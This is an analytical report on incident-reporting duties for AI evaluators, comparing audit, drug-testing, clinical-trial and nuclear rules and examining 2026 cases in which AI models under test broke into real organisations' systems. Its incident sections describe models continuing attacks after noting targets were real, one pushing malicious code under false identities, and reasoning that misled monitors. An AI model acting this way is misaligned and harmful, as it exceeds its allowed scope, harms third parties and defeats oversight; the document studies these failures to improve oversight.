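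4. The company then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and to send the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If no copy arrives, the auditor has one more business day to give the SEC its report. It may choose to resign, but it still has to send the report.

Private parties can't sue the auditor over a finding, conclusion or statement in a report it makes to the SEC under these steps. The SEC can fine an auditor that wilfully fails to make a required report. The protection from lawsuits doesn't cover what the auditor tells management at the start, and it doesn't stop the company from choosing a different auditor the next year.

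The early steps cover almost any sign of illegality, but very little should reach the SEC, because the company first gets several chances to act and then a day to report itself.

Only the last two steps of the ladder have a fixed deadline, and they begin only after the auditor has concluded that the act is material and that the company has failed to deal with it. An auditor that wants to keep the client has an incentive to find that management is still working on the problem. A version for AI audits would need a deadline for reaching those conclusions. It would also need a different trigger, since a strange transcript is rarely evidence that anyone broke the law.

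### Drug tests that give the wrong answer

eCFR's *Production record review*, a US federal regulation, requires drug manufacturers to thoroughly investigate any unexplained discrepancy in a batch's records, as well as any failure to meet a specification. A yield above the expected maximum counts as a discrepancy, so if a batch produces too many tablets, the manufacturer must find out where the extra ones came from, even though the batch may harm nobody. The investigation must extend to other batches and other drugs that may have the same fault, and the manufacturer must keep a written record of its conclusions.

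Drug manufacturers often pay outside laboratories to do their testing, which makes those laboratories a close parallel to contracted AI auditors. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) describes how they should handle an out-of-specification result. This is a result outside the accepted limits, such as a drug testing at 89% of its labelled strength when the permitted range is 90% to 110%. The guidance is non-binding advice about binding rules.

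An analyst who gets an unexpected result with no obvious explanation keeps the test material, if it is stable, and tells a supervisor. The supervisor checks the method, raw data, calculations, instruments and chemicals. If the supervisor finds clear evidence of a laboratory error, the laboratory can invalidate the result, but it must keep the original data and record an explanation. If the evidence is unclear, the laboratory sends its data, findings and supporting documents to the client's quality unit, which also investigates the manufacturing process. If a contract laboratory can't find the cause, it should report every test result, including the passing ones, to the client on the certificate that accompanies the tests.

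The laboratory may therefore discard a bad result only once it has established what went wrong. It can't discard a result just because it looks like a mistake or because a statistical test marks it as an outlier. An AI auditor that dismissed a strange run as a glitch without finding the cause would break this rule.

Repeating the test doesn't remove the problem either. FDA inspectors have found companies that repeated a test until it passed and then ignored the earlier failures, a practice the agency calls "testing into compliance". A laboratory should set the maximum number of repeats in advance.

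Averages can hide just as much. Results of 89%, 90% and 91% average 90%, which passes, but together they suggest that the drug really is too weak. Results of 80%, 85% and 105% have the same average but suggest a problem with the batch or the test. The client should therefore judge the batch by the individual results. AI evaluations often reduce hundreds of runs to one success rate, which can also hide odd runs.

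An investigation can end without an answer. In one of the FDA's examples, a first test gives 89.5% and seven repeats all give about 99%. Nobody can find a laboratory error, and the production records look normal. The quality unit might still decide to release the batch. It can make that decision because the laboratory reported the bad result, which allowed the unit to weigh it.

The contract can't remove these responsibilities. FDA's *Contract Manufacturing Arrangements for Drugs* (2016) recommends a written quality agreement with procedures for sending the client all laboratory results. The agreement should be separate, or at least separable, from the commercial contract, and shouldn't cover confidentiality or price. FDA inspectors may read it. An AI developer that put reporting duties in a separate document could show it to a regulator without revealing what it pays the auditor.

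In a hypothetical case from the same guidance, a contract laboratory uses its client's test method and keeps getting results outside the limits. It blames its sample preparation but carries on testing without identifying the exact problem. When inspectors arrive, it argues that the client is responsible because the method is the client's. The FDA's view is that both may be responsible. An AI auditor that runs a developer's test software and notices it behaving oddly could make the same excuse.

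The manufacturer has a narrower duty to the regulator. It must alert the FDA within three working days if a bad result concerns an approved drug it has already distributed, unless it shows within that time that the result was invalid.

### Clinical trials and the 2010 change

The doctor who runs a clinical trial at one hospital is called an investigator, and the company behind the trial is the sponsor. Investigators regularly see patients fall ill, often from the disease the trial is meant to treat. An older version of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigator reports* required them to report an adverse effect to the sponsor if they could reasonably regard the drug as the cause or probable cause, so reporting depended on the doctor's judgment.

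In 2010 the FDA removed that filter for serious events. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigator reports* (2011), an investigator must immediately report any serious adverse event to the sponsor, whether or not it seems related to the drug, and must include an assessment of whether the drug might have caused it. Serious events include deaths, hospital admissions and lasting incapacity. The same duty was in force in January 2025, according to FindLaw. In draft guidance, the FDA interprets "immediately" as generally within one calendar day, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. The investigator must also record less serious events and report them to the sponsor on a timetable set in the trial's plan.

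The investigator now includes an opinion in the report instead of using it to decide whether to send one. An AI auditor could do the same with the folder listing by marking it "probably harmless" and sending it to the developer anyway.

The FDA moved in the opposite direction, narrowing what sponsors must report to the government. Previously a sponsor had to report any serious and unexpected experience associated with the use of the drug. eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, the current rule for trials of experimental drugs, requires a report of such an experience only if there is evidence suggesting that the drug caused it. One case is enough if the event is rare and strongly linked to drugs in general, such as some kinds of liver injury. One or a few cases may be enough if the event is uncommon among the people taking the drug, such as a torn tendon. If the event is common in those patients anyway,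 the sponsor has to compare its rate in the drug group with its rate in a control group.

The FDA made the change because a single common event can't be interpreted. *New FDA Regulation to Improve Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials* (2011) explains that the sponsor must analyse such events together and report them only if an imbalance between the groups suggests that the drug caused them.

Suppose 1,000 older patients take a drug and 1,000 take a placebo, and about 1% of people like them have a heart attack during the trial. If the drug is harmless, about ten people in each group will have one. The FDA would learn almost nothing from ten separate reports from the drug group. But if 25 people in the drug group and ten in the placebo group have heart attacks, the comparison is informative, because with a harmless drug, a split of those 35 heart attacks at least that lopsided against the drug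 would occur less than 1% of the time.

No single investigator could see this. If 50 hospitals share the patients equally, each has 20 people on the drug and would expect 0.2 heart attacks among them. The sponsor can make the comparison only if every hospital reports every heart attack, including those that seem unrelated to the drug. The narrow duty to report to the government therefore depends on the wide duty to report to the sponsor. OpenAI's matched coding tasks allowed a similar comparison for AI and revealed Astra's weaker work on safety research.

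Overload is therefore a reason to summarise reports before they reach the regulator, but it is no reason for investigators to tell the sponsor less.

The arrangement puts a lot of trust in the sponsor, which wants the drug approved and also decides whether the evidence is strong enough to report. The sponsor used to have 15 calendar days to report from when it first received the information. The 15 days now start when it determines that the information qualifies, so a slow decision delays the deadline. The exception is unexpected deaths and life-threatening reactions that the drug may have caused, which the sponsor must report within seven days of first receiving the information. An AI rule that borrowed the 15-day version would let a developer delay reporting by analysing the evidence slowly.

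Two other parts of the eCFR rule could be useful for AI. The sponsor has to send its safety reports to the FDA and to every investigator who is giving patients the drug, so a doctor in one hospital learns about a danger that appeared in another. Filing a report also doesn't count as admitting that the drug caused the harm. If the law treated entries in an anomaly log the same way, a developer might worry less that a long log would embarrass it later.

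### Nuclear parts and the supplier who can't tell

10 CFR Part 21, a rule of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, covers companies that supply safety-related parts and services to nuclear plants. A deviation is a departure from the technical requirements in the purchasing documents. A supplier that discovers one normally has 60 days to evaluate whether it could create a substantial safety hazard. If it could, the supplier must report it to the Commission.

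Often the supplier can't tell whether a deviation is dangerous. A valve that closes half a second late may be harmless in one pipe and dangerous in another, and the manufacturer may not know which pipe the plant has put it in. If the supplier determines that it can't evaluate the deviation, it must inform the purchasers or affected plants within five working days so that they can evaluate it.

An AI auditor with only API access is in much the same position as the valve maker. Under a rule like Part 21, being unable to tell whether an anomaly is important would be a reason to report it. An auditor under time pressure may instead treat that uncertainty as a reason to leave the anomaly out.

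### The rules side by side

| Who reports | Trigger | Who judges significance | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial auditor, on errors in the accounts | Any misstatement that isn't clearly trivial | The auditor, but any doubt means the error goes on the list | Management; in the UK, uncorrected errors also go to those who oversee it | In good time for management to correct them |
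| Financial auditor, on weak controls | Any weakness the auditor knows about | The auditor | Management; the audit committee also receives the significant ones | Before the auditor issues its report |
| Financial auditor, on illegal acts | Information that an illegal act may have occurred | The auditor | Management and the audit committee, then the board, then the SEC | As soon as practicable; one business day at the SEC stage |
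| Drug manufacturer, on its own records | Any unexplained discrepancy or failed specification | Its quality unit | Its own written record | None stated |
| Contract drug laboratory | An out-of-specification result without a proven laboratory error | The client's quality unit | The client | No fixed number of days |
| Drug manufacturer, to the regulator | An out-of-specification result for an approved drug already distributed | The manufacturer, which can avoid reporting only by showing that the result is invalid | FDA | Three working days |
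| Trial investigator | Any serious adverse event | The investigator gives an opinion but can't hold the report back | The sponsor | Immediately |
| Trial sponsor | A serious, unexpected event with evidence that the drug caused it | The sponsor | FDA and all participating investigators | 15 days after deciding that it qualifies; seven days after receipt if fatal or life-threatening |
| Nuclear supplier | A deviation that it can't evaluate | The purchaser | Purchasers or affected plants | Five working days |

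### Which trigger suits an unexplained anomaly

A threshold based on severity seems not to require reporting the folder listing, since nothing bad came of it. The accountants' version would require it, because the auditor could leave the listing out only if sure that it was inconsequential by its nature and in any number, and an auditor who doesn't know why the agent listed the folder can't be sure of that. The provision on doubt accounts for most of the difference. A severity threshold that leaves out anything "probably minor" would produce a very different report from the same forty oddities than one that leaves out only what is "clearly trivial".

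If auditors must report whatever lacks an explanation, as in drug testing, they report the folder listing and can leave out the tool that timed out, provided a log shows the timeout. This rule fits the problem well, but drug companies have to investigate as well as report, and two people with four days can't investigate forty oddities thoroughly. The FDA also assumes in its rules that laboratory errors are fairly rare.

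The nuclear trigger avoids this because the supplier can hand over what it can't evaluate. How much an auditor hands over would also depend on its access. An auditor with only API access would pass on most of what it saw, while an embedded evaluator with training logs would have to settle more of the questions itself. However, an auditor could avoid the work by claiming that it can't evaluate anything and sending the developer a pile of transcripts. An overconfident auditor could wrongly decide that it understood the folder listing and not pass it on.

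The best approach for AI is probably to combine the accountants' list with the nuclear supplier's option of passing on what it can't evaluate. The auditor would log every anomaly except those that are clearly trivial or have a proven, harmless cause, and would tell the developer which ones it couldn't evaluate. It could do both without finding out why the agent opened the folder.

In all four fields, the duty to tell the client or employer is wider than the duty to tell the government. This makes sense if the client has the information to interpret an odd result and if false alarms do more harm outside the company. But it lets the client decide what the government hears, often about the client's own product. These fields have some protection against this. Section 10A lets the auditor go to the SEC if the company won't, and FDA inspectors can compare a laboratory's records with what its client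 did. An AI developer's duties to a regulator come from newer statutes. A wide duty to report to the developer would be much less useful if nobody outside the company could check what it did with the reports.

### Where AI evaluation lacks a baseline

All these professions compare their observations with a written standard. A drug has a permitted range, a valve has its purchasing documents and a set of accounts has the accounting rules. When a test gives 89% and the minimum is 90%, everyone can agree that the result is out of range before anyone argues about why. Few such standards exist for AI model behaviour. An AI auditor calls a behaviour an anomaly because the auditor didn't expect it, but another auditor might have.

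An evaluator who has watched hundreds of agents look through folders may therefore report less than a beginner would, because the behaviour no longer seems surprising. A contract that required auditors to report "deviations", without saying from what, could cover almost nothing or almost everything.

Clinical trials offer a partial solution, since they also deal with a complicated system that nobody can fully specify. The drug's sponsor summarises what it knows about the drug in an investigator brochure. An event in the trial is unexpected if the brochure doesn't list it at the severity and level of detail that the doctor observed. If the brochure mentions only hepatitis, for example, the death of liver tissue is still unexpected. An event is also unexpected if the brochure mentions it only as a problem that similar drugs have caused.

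A developer could give its auditors a similar list of known behaviours, with rough frequencies. An entry such as "Agents sometimes look at nearby files" wouldn't cover an agent that searches for the answers to its test, because that is more specific and more serious. The list would also keep five evaluators from each reporting the same harmless behaviour. A developer might be tempted to make the list very broad, so it would need to include the rule on severity and detail.

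An earlier version of the model can also serve as a baseline. If the old version listed unrelated folders in one run out of 1,000 and the new one does it in one out of 50, the auditor can report the difference without deciding what the right rate is.

Repeat tests are less informative for AI than for drugs. A chemist can test the same solution again, and seven good results are strong evidence that the first one was a fluke. A model can behave differently each time it gets the same task. If an agent lists an unrelated folder in one run out of 200, an auditor who repeats the task 20 times will see nothing unusual about 90% of the time, even though the agent still has the tendency. The auditor would need about 600 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing it again. An auditor who writes "did not recur" should therefore report the number of attempts.

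The missing baseline is much less of a problem for the test environment than for the model, because someone decides in advance whether a test should have an internet connection, which files the agent may open and how long its tools have to respond. These are specifications, and a breach of one is as easy to establish as it is for a drug that tests at 89%. The four incidents in which Claude models reached real outside systems began with such a breach. Developers and auditors could adopt the drug laboratories' rule for the environment now, and require a report whenever the set-up differs from its written description and nobody has established why.

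## Telling the developer: the 2026 test breaches and the contract terms they call for

Irregular, a security company, built the tests behind Anthropic's four incidents. It also tested models for other large AI developers, and models from OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems too. Anthropic found its own cases and told Irregular about them, whereas a reporting duty is meant to make the auditor tell the developer. Even so, a duty to report whatever the auditor noticed might have changed nothing, since nobody has shown that Irregular noticed anything.

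### How the models reached real systems

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions told Claude that it had no internet access but set no limits on where it could look. The machines did have internet access, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular.

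Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on one exercise in which the model played the accomplice of a malicious employee at a medium-sized company. Irregular had invented the company's name and thought it was unused, but a little-known real website had the same name. The instructions included the correct addresses inside the simulated network, and the vast majority of runs stayed there. In a handful, the model targeted the real website instead.

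Anthropic first found three incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the matching name in four separate runs and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public site, and 15 outside systems ran it. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application. OpenAI (2026) describes one more break-in, at a real website with the same name as a fictional target. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for a similar breach by Meta's Muse Spark. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems.

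The dates come from several accounts. One is a letter to Anthropic from Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | Anthropic |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic found first | Anthropic |
| May | Gemini breaks into three companies' systems | Constantin |
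| June | Anthropic's research model breaks into an outside organisation | Casar |
| July 23 | Anthropic begins reviewing transcripts, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and suspends all its cybersecurity evaluations | Anthropic |
| July 24 | Anthropic identifies three incidents | Anthropic |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations | Anthropic |
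| July 29 | Irregular notifies OpenAI | OpenAI |
| July 30 | Anthropic goes public | Anthropic |
| August 4 | OpenAI goes public | OpenAI |
| August 5 | Meta goes public | Willison |
| August | Anthropic discovers the January incident | Anthropic |
| September 18 | Google goes public | Constantin |

According to Constantin, Irregular says it told the relevant developers in late July. Anthropic says that it told Irregular, but both statements can be true if Irregular meant its other clients. Meta says it learned of its model's breach from Irregular, according to OODA Loop's *Meta AI model hacked outside company adding to concerns over rogue bots*. Most likely, Anthropic told Irregular on July 27, and Irregular then found related cases in other clients' tests and began telling those clients.

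If so, the news took about two days to get from Anthropic to OpenAI by way of Irregular. Detecting the breaches took much longer, about three months for the April breach and about seven for the January one. A contract that only speeds up notice would have shortened the two days but not the time to detection.

### Signs in the transcripts

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. Six of those runs, or one in 23,501, were part of the three incidents. Irregular gives a similar figure of fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations.

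Those six transcripts contained plain signs that something was wrong. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system it had reached was real, but carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package would be a real attack if it was on the real internet. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the machines' clocks showed 2026, which it took as proof that the set-up was staged. The research model noticed that a machine it had broken into belonged to a cloud account with no connection to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

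Anyone who read one of those passages would have had good reason to report it. But a reviewer who picked 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts at random would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance.

In its defence, Irregular makes the related point that its logs are full of attacks by design, so ordinary monitoring tools flag nearly everything. It adds that the real break-ins usually came late in a run, after hundreds of steps. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. Anthropic's models worked actively for 10 to 34 hours in each incident run, so a long run could use up about half the available time before anyone read its logs.

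This is a fair account of why reading transcripts is hard, but a weaker excuse for missing the open connection, which didn't depend on what the model chose to do. Somebody could have tried to open an outside web page from the test machines before the first run. Software could also have compared the addresses a model contacted with the list of simulated machines, without judging whether the model's behaviour looked suspicious. Anthropic lists checks on every internet path and live monitoring of logs among the measures that could have exposed the problem sooner, and accepts that both it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

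The first review also missed the January incident. Anthropic had wanted to disclose quickly, so it relied on AI agents to search the transcripts, and the agents missed the set of runs containing the incident, which also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while assembling transcripts requested by METR, an outside investigator Anthropic had brought in. Anthropic ran its search of 481 million transcripts only after this discovery.

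A model's reasoning can also mislead the automated monitors that review it, which matters for any plan to let software compile the anomaly log. Anthropic tested several of its newer monitors on the incidents. Those that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but those that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's insistence that it was in a simulation convinced them too. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when they saw each piece of output from the test machines alone, without the reasoning that had led up to it. A monitor that sees the output without the model's reasoning may therefore be the better source for a log, at least for faults of this kind.

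Anthropic has also changed its explanation. In July it wrote that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. The early report was still useful, because Irregular and the victims needed to know in July that the break-ins had happened, even though a good explanation could wait.

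### Did anyone notice before July 23?

Nobody has established publicly whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular saw unexpected traffic or odd transcripts before July 23. Anthropic says neither company knew about the misconfiguration until Anthropic's own review, but someone could still have seen a strange network address, or read a remark about a real company, and dismissed it without realising the environment was misconfigured.

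Casar had asked Anthropic the broader question on August 10, and he wrote on September 2 that its reply had not addressed it. He asked again whether anyone at either company had observed anomalous activity, including unexpected outbound traffic. He also asked whether anyone had collected network logs and whose job it was to review them. He had reason to press the point because OpenAI had by then acknowledged that one of its teams saw its agents communicating without authorisation in late May, well before the Hugging Face attack, and that the significance of this was not escalated.

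In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told a conference that the fix had been "actually very straightforward". "It was solved during the same day where everything happened," he said, according to Bloomberg. The breaches took place in several months, so Lahav may well have meant the day Irregular learned of them, and his remark doesn't show that Irregular knew about the fault before July. He has published few technical details that would settle it.

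The answer affects what a contract should require. If nobody noticed anything, the contract needed a duty to check, because a duty to report what one notices would have been useless. If somebody did notice and thought it too minor to mention, a lower reporting threshold could have prevented most of the breaches. A dated anomaly log would at least make it possible to find out which happened.

### Irregular's account and its critics

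Irregular attributes the name clash to "human oversight". It says the developers' disclosures all refer to one underlying issue, not to materially separate incidents. It also says it has dealt with the fault and made sure the affected parties knew. Lahav has since blamed human error and time pressure. Semafor reports that Irregular has cut off all internet access for the models it tests, although the company still argues that some tests are only realistic with internet access.

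The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* collects the objections. Irregular did not give the total number of incidents or any dates. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that an outside reader could not falsify anything in the post. He also objected that several break-ins with a shared cause are not a single incident. For reporting purposes, he is clearly right. An evaluator can describe a fault once, but it has to list each affected run and organisation separately because each victim has its own systems to repair.

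Woodward also noticed that Irregular seems to give three explanations for the name clash: a failed check, a website too obscure to find, and the risk that someone registers a matching name after the test is built. He argues that Irregular's plan to recheck names continually would directly address only the last of these, though a second search might also find a site that the first one missed. Responding to Irregular's complaint that monitoring is difficult, Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec said that monitoring is essentially the job.

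Irregular's post says that affected third parties were told, contrary to The Record's report that it didn't say whether they had been. But the post doesn't say who was told or when, which a client would need to know to check the claim.

### How the UK government's testers handled a similar case

Days after Anthropic began its review, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a breach of its own. It was testing seven models in 122 runs of a hacking exercise, this time with internet access deliberately switched on so that the models could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the security team received an alert on July 28 about data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour.

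They found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval, but a human reviewer refused it. AISI found no resulting harm. It published the counts, the models' names and the dates about a week after the runs ended, and began checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

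AISI's disclosure was much more useful than Irregular's, and its breach lasted days instead of months. AISI was also lucky in how it found out, because the alert came from general security monitoring rather than anything built to watch the test. AISI had somebody looking at the network traffic, which held the useful evidence, as it had at Irregular.

AISI was slower to tell at least one developer. OpenAI says that it heard on August 3, six days after the alert, and it published its own statement the next day. AISI may have found OpenAI's two actions late, because the alert concerned Mythos 5 and staff spent days going through the other runs. But AISI could have sent a one-line warning on July 28 that OpenAI's model had been in the affected tests, and OpenAI could then have started looking through its own records.

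A contract modelled only on the Irregular case would not have covered this one, because the open connection was part of AISI's plan. The anomaly was what the models did with it. AISI had specified which simulated networks its agents could attack, but not what they could do on the open internet. A reporting duty therefore also has to cover contact with systems outside the agreed scope.

A smaller fault in AISI's setup also contributed. In some runs, incorrect instructions led the agent to believe there was no solution within the permitted scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods, although some agents misbehaved with correct instructions too. An evaluator might quietly fix a mistake in a prompt and leave it out of the report.

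### What existing guidance covers

The accounts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular don't quote their contracts, so it is unclear what Irregular had to report. OpenAI has promised to set clearer procedures for notification and escalation with its outside testers. Anthropic says it has set requirements for partners that test unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Irregular wants a clearer process for documenting each test's set-up, and wants a framework for sharing transcripts to be agreed in advance.

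Five contract terms would cover most of what went wrong: immediate notice of defined events, an anomaly log delivered with the report, retention of transcripts and configurations, notice of faults found after the engagement, and a right to know which past runs a fault affected. Two guidance documents address some of these terms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes practice among large developers a year before the breaches and doesn't claim to set standards. *Best Practice* (2026) advises outside evaluators and comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union.

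| Term | Frontier Model Forum | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice | Nothing specific; clear communication channels for outside specialists who supplement a developer's team | No notice to the developer; evaluators document problems and consider rerunning the affected parts |
| Anomaly log | No log; comprehensive reporting of results, and transparency about limitations and uncertainties | Evaluators read failed and anomalous transcripts and sort the failures into categories, but have no duty to hand over the list |
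| Retention | Strict protocols for handling data; nothing on keeping transcripts | Evaluators keep full logs, with the model version, code version and settings; no minimum period |
| Faults found later | Nothing | Nothing; debugging takes place alongside the tests |
| Which past runs a fault affected | Nothing | No right to an answer, but labelled versions and tagged logs would make one possible |

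The network's advice is the more useful of the two, though it was written for simpler tests and excludes evaluations of AI agents from its scope. The network notes that many of the practices still apply to those evaluations. It also advises evaluators to disable internet access when a test doesn't need it.

It is quite demanding about one kind of small anomaly. If a model says it thinks it is being tested, the evaluator should report this with the results and discuss how it might affect them. That might have covered Mythos 5's repeated remarks that its surroundings were simulated, but the instructions had told the model that it was in a simulation, so an evaluator would have expected such remarks.

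### Notice and the anomaly log

The contract should name the events that require immediate notice instead of relying on the evaluator's view of what is serious. These should include a test environment that differs from its written description and a model that contacts a system outside the agreed scope. The parties could add the use of weaker safeguards than they agreed, or a model obtaining somebody else's passwords or data. Most of these events should be rare enough that the developer won't receive too many notices. Harmless differences in set-up, such as a newer version of a tool, are more common, so the contract should exempt those that are clearly trivial.

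The deadline should run from the first sign, to avoid the delays that the 15-day rule for drug companies allows.

This requires a written description to compare the environment with, and that description may be more useful than any of the clauses that refer to it. Anthropic and Irregular each seem to have thought that the other understood the arrangement. If they had filled in a page headed "network access" together, they might have discovered the misunderstanding before running anything.

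All anomalies that fall short of a defined event, such as an agent listing an unrelated folder, go in the log. In a hacking test, attacks on the simulated targets are expected and don't count as anomalies, but an attempt to connect to an unknown address does.

The log should record who or what noticed each anomaly, and the date. It should also record how much material the evaluator examined and by what method. "We found three incidents" was true of Anthropic's first search, but a list of the transcript sets it covered would have given someone a chance to spot the missing set.

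### Records that outlast the engagement

Anthropic could investigate the January incident in August because the transcripts still existed. If the contract had let either party delete transcripts after 90 days, the January one could have been gone by early May, and an April one at some point between the end of June and late July. Anyone looking later might then have missed one or both incidents. Keeping all transcripts for a year would have covered every known case.

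Transcripts alone aren't enough. A commentary in SC Media proposes that every evaluation should leave a dated record of the environment version, the network access actually in force, the list of targets, the model and its safeguards, and the location of the stored evidence. The actual network access is the important item because everyone believed that Irregular's environment was isolated, so a record of the intended setting would have listed every faulty run as isolated. The evaluator has to test the access, for example by attempting an outside connection, and record the result.

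Some evidence is dangerous to keep, which is why contracts for security testing normally specify how the tester will destroy it. The transcripts from these incidents contain working attacks, stolen passwords and other people's data, so a small evaluator that kept them for years would be a target for thieves. The parties could reduce the risk by having the developer hold the transcripts, since it probably has better security, while the evaluator keeps the configuration records and a secure fingerprint of each file (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file). They could also black out stolen passwords. These risks don't justify deleting the record that a run took place, or the settings it used.

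### Faults that come to light later

Evaluators work for several clients on shared infrastructure, but their contracts tend to cover one engagement at a time. If a clause requires notice only when the client's own data or test is involved, it may not apply to a fault the evaluator discovers during someone else's test. SC Media therefore proposes that when an evaluator finds a material fault in a configuration that a client's runs used, it must tell that client, no matter whose test revealed the fault or how long ago the runs took place.

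Irregular appears to have done this for OpenAI and Meta without any known obligation. If a contract clause required it, clients wouldn't have to rely on Irregular's goodwill or on publicity like that July's. The evaluator can usually describe the faulty configuration without naming the client that found it.

Developers should have the same duty to tell their auditors. On Thursday, July 23, Anthropic found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet and suspended its tests. It identified the three incidents on Friday and told Irregular on Monday. Four days is quick by most standards, but Irregular had other clients, and it isn't known whether any of them were running the same exercise that weekend.

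A client told only that some of its past tests may have been faulty has a great deal of work to do to find them. The client therefore also needs the right to have the evaluator match past runs to the faulty configuration and return a list of those affected. SC Media points out that this is very hard to do afterwards if nobody prepared for it, because logs expire and the people who ran the test may not be the people who maintain the environment. With good records, the evaluator can do it with a database query. Anthropic had no such list, so it had to search its transcripts.

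### An illustrative clause

The following text is an illustration. It doesn't come from any actual contract.

> 1. The evaluator will tell the developer's named contact within 24 hours after its staff or monitoring tools first detect a sign that (a) the test environment differs from the attached description, unless the difference is clearly trivial, or (b) a model has contacted a system outside the agreed scope. The evaluator will not wait to establish the cause.
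> 2. The evaluator will deliver with its report a dated log of all other anomalies, except those that are clearly trivial or have a proven, harmless cause. The log will state what material the evaluator examined, and how.
> 3. Before each set of runs, the evaluator will test the environment's network access from every machine the model can use. The parties will keep the result, the configuration, the network logs and the transcripts for two years.
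> 4. If either party learns during those two years of a material fault in an environment used for the developer's runs, it will tell the other within 24 hours. The evaluator will list the affected runs within ten working days. This applies even if the fault was found in work for another client.

In the January case, the attached description would have said that the environment had no internet access. Under paragraph 3, the evaluator would have tried an outside connection before the first run, and it would have worked. Because the environment didn't match its description, the evaluator would have had 24 hours to tell Anthropic. If Anthropic had then fixed the fault or stopped the evaluation, the January breach and the later ones caused by the same fault would not have happened. However, the evaluator would have had to try the connection from the right machines. Anthropic says the misconfiguration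 affected machines that Claude accessed during the evaluation, so a check from the evaluator's own control computer might have found nothing wrong.

Suppose the evaluator skips the check or does it badly. In the April runs, the model writes that its target is a real company. That is a sign under paragraph 1(b), but only if a person or a monitoring tool detects it. If nobody does, Anthropic receives no notice under the clause, and the breaches continue until July. The log would have no entry about the sign either, though its statement of what the evaluator had examined might show Anthropic that nobody had looked at the network traffic.

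The clause would have ended the affair a little sooner. Anthropic saw the first signs on July 23, so it would have had until July 24 to tell Irregular, and Irregular would have had until July 25 to tell OpenAI. OpenAI actually heard on July 29. Irregular's list of affected runs would have been due on August 7 and, if the records were sound, would have included the January run. Anthropic found that run in August, but only because METR needed the transcripts.

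For AISI's tests, paragraph 1(b) would have applied to the developer of Mythos 5 on July 28. OpenAI's position is less clear, because the first alert concerned a different company's model. Paragraph 4 would probably have covered OpenAI, since its runs also had no limit on internet use, but a lawyer could argue that the lack of a limit was a deliberate choice and therefore not a fault. A better draft might require notice to every developer whose model was in the same set of runs.

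Trying a connection or sending an email takes minutes, and most evaluators can afford two years of storage. Keeping configuration records good enough to produce a list of affected runs is more expensive, and would be much harder for a team of two than for Irregular, which has raised $80 million. Small evaluators could use a developer's environment instead, in which case the developer should take on the obligations in paragraph 3.

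The clause also gives evaluators a reason to look less closely. Paragraph 1 applies only to signs that somebody detects, so an evaluator that reads fewer transcripts will have fewer notices to send. The compulsory connection test removes that incentive for one kind of fault. No equally simple test exists for odd behaviour by the model itself, so the developer has to judge from the log whether the evaluator looked hard enough.

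The clause also does not require anyone to tell the victims. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not detected the break-ins and learned of them because Anthropic chose to contact them.

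## Telling anyone beyond the developer: publication rights, redactions and confidentiality

An auditor may be the first to learn that a model has broken into a third party's website and still have no right to warn the owner, because contracts normally treat what the auditor sees as confidential to the developer. Over the past year, auditors have won more freedom to publish their conclusions, but they are not required to use it.

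### OpenAI's terms for outside testers

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes illustrative excerpts from the company's contracts with organisations that test its models before release. Under these terms, testers may use their work non-commercially for research and academic publication, but OpenAI must approve the text in writing before publication. Testers also need advance written permission to disclose any of OpenAI's confidential information.

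"Confidential Information" covers almost everything a tester could see. It includes whatever the tester learns about OpenAI's business and technology, the tester's own work product, and the terms of the contract. It also includes the outputs of any model, version or snapshot that OpenAI hasn't released to the public by the proposed publication date.

Suppose an evaluator tests three snapshots of an OpenAI model, and only the second, running as an agent, lists the contents of a folder unrelated to its task. OpenAI then releases the third. The transcript stays confidential because OpenAI never released the second snapshot. But the evaluator has particular reason to wonder about the anomaly, because later training may have removed the habit or taught the model to hide it.

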